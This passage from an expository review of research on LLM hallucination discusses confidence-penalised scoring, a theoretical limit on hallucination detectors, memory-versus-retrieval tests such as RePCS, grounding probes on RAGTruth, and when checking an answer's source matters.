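Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give either full marks or none, and admitting ignorance earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday does better, earning 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a target of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a guess with an even chance of being right loses four points on average. Terven and colleagues use the same rule on a different scale. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

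Training experiments support part of this. In an earlier phase of their work, Terven and colleagues trained three models with a penalty for mistakes and compared them with models trained on right-or-wrong scoring. All three models did better on both question sets when trained with the penalty, but the final test used the same kind of penalty, which favours models trained with it.

A better scoring rule can reduce guessing, but it does not reliably make a model answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds a target. When Terven and colleagues varied the penalty to match a threshold stated in the question, the results differed too much between training runs to show a benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and its coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine comparisons.

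### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that a detector cannot, in general, work by learning what true statements look like and flagging everything else.

In this setting, the detector receives an endless list of true statements and can check, for any statement, whether the model would produce it. The detector must decide whether the model ever produces a false statement. It may revise its verdict any number of times, but it must eventually settle on the right one.

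For example, suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or only those up to some limit are. The model produces every whole number, so it makes errors only if there is a limit. The detector sees a list of true statements that starts 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there is no limit, it must eventually report that the model makes no errors, perhaps after it sees 1,000. But it would have seen the same list if 1,000 were the limit. If the list then repeats old numbers until the detector reports errors, it can continue with 1,001, and the same problem recurs. No amount of data is enough, because a missing statement might be false or might be true but not listed yet.

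Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. This example fails because a learner can eventually tell from the smallest number in the list which multiples are true. The mistake does not affect the theorem, which states that detection is possible exactly when a learner could identify the full set of true statements from examples. Most collections of possible truths do not allow this.

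If the list also includes false statements, labelled as false, detection always becomes possible. The detector goes through the labelled falsehoods and reports a problem as soon as it finds one the model would produce. Any falsehood the model produces will eventually appear in the list.

Karbasi and colleagues take this result as support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled. Experiments suggest that labels help, but the proof is weaker support than it seems, because its detector only looks up statements that someone has already labelled and doesn't have to recognise new falsehoods. The proof also assumes perfect labels and sets no limit on how long detection may take.

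Neither result rules out checking a single answer. The impossibility theorem is about determining, with eventual certainty, whether a model's entire output is free of errors. A person can still look up where Tove Jansson was born, and a detector that is right 90% of the time can be useful.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and give them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It may then also be unclear whether the model used the documents or relied on what it learned in training.

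Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, test this by running the model with the documents and again without them. They compare the two sets of token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(with documents) × ln[P(with documents) / P(without documents)]

Suppose a model gives "Helsinki" a probability of 0.9 and "Stockholm" 0.1 with a document, but 0.5 each without it. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same in both runs. RePCS treats a divergence below a cut-off as a sign that the model relied on memory. It sets the cut-off using 500 questions whose answers the model can't have learned in training.

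On 10,000 questions about wireless networks, RePCS had an AUROC of 0.918. When set to catch 95% of the cases labelled as memorised, it also flagged 36% of the others. Le and colleagues labelled a question as memorised if its answer was in a fixed database, and as new if it needed fresh network measurements. They did not check whether the models had memorised the database, so RePCS may partly have detected the difference between the two kinds of question.

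A low divergence is also ambiguous, even with good labels. If a model already assigns a high probability to Helsinki as Jansson's birthplace, a document that agrees will hardly change the probabilities, whether or not the model used it. A document that contradicts the model's memory, as the false capitals in *Memory vs. Context?* do, makes a clearer test. Le and colleagues describe RePCS as a black-box method, but it needs token probabilities, which some commercial models no longer provide.

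### Checking whether the document supports the answer

For a user who has the document, knowing whether it supports the answer is usually more helpful. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) run the document, question and finished answer through a separate model, the observer. They average the observer's hidden states at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, then use a linear probe to estimate the probability that some part of the answer lacks support. This works even when the weights of the model that wrote the answer are secret, as does the test in which Srey and colleagues passed claims through a second model.

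The probe was trained on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported passages, and tested on 2,700 others. Its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 across four observers. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, although a better prompt might narrow the gap. Combining the best probe with a detector that marks individual unsupported passages raised the AUROC to 0.92.

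Supervised probes in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison did no better than chance on RAGTruth. The training data probably explains much of the difference. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on whether trivia answers were right, without documents, the AUROC on RAGTruth fell to between 0.64 and 0.72, although these probes also differed in other ways.

This method also works less well when errors are rare. About 35% of all the test responses contained something unsupported, but for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the rate was close to 10%, and the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 at the standard cut-off. Newer models may make fewer such errors, so a company using the probe would have to choose its own cut-off. The probe also did much worse on summaries and dialogues from another benchmark.

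An answer with support can still be false, because the document may be wrong. If the search misses the document that supports a true answer, a checker that treats missing support as an error will flag that answer.

### Does provenance matter if the claim can be checked?

There is a strong case that users deciding whether to believe an answer don't need to know if it was recalled or interpolated. Either kind can be right or wrong, so even a perfect test for the difference would leave them unsure. A reliable biography settles where Astrid Lindgren was born, whether the model had stored the fact or inferred it from her name. Checking a source also works for errors caused by strong associations, which are hard for detectors to catch. A biography of Obama gives his birthplace as Honolulu, however strongly the model links him to Chicago.

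Some answers can be checked without a written source. A calculator can confirm a sum that appears nowhere in the training corpus. A proof checker can confirm a new theorem, and a test can show whether a program works on the cases it covers. Interpolated answers of this kind are often easier to verify than recalled facts.

Some claims can't be checked in any of these ways. The only web page that gave an obscure botanist's birthday may have disappeared since the model trained on it. A company may hold the only copy of a document, or the available sources may all have copied the claim from one another, or possibly from a model's earlier output. In these cases, evidence about whether the model recalled the answer can change how much to trust it. A birthday recalled from the missing web page is probably right, while a guess is almost certainly wrong.

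It is also hardest to tell where the answer came from in such cases. Nobody can search for the date without the original page, and a user of a commercial model can't inspect its hidden states or retrain it. Rewording the question may expose a guess, but a date that stays the same across rewordings could still be wrong.

Sometimes the question is where an answer came from, rather than whether it is correct. Checking that song lyrics are accurate doesn't show whether a model memorised them, and checking that a proof is valid doesn't show whose ideas it used. A correct answer to an old problem also isn't enough to show a school whether a model can solve new ones.
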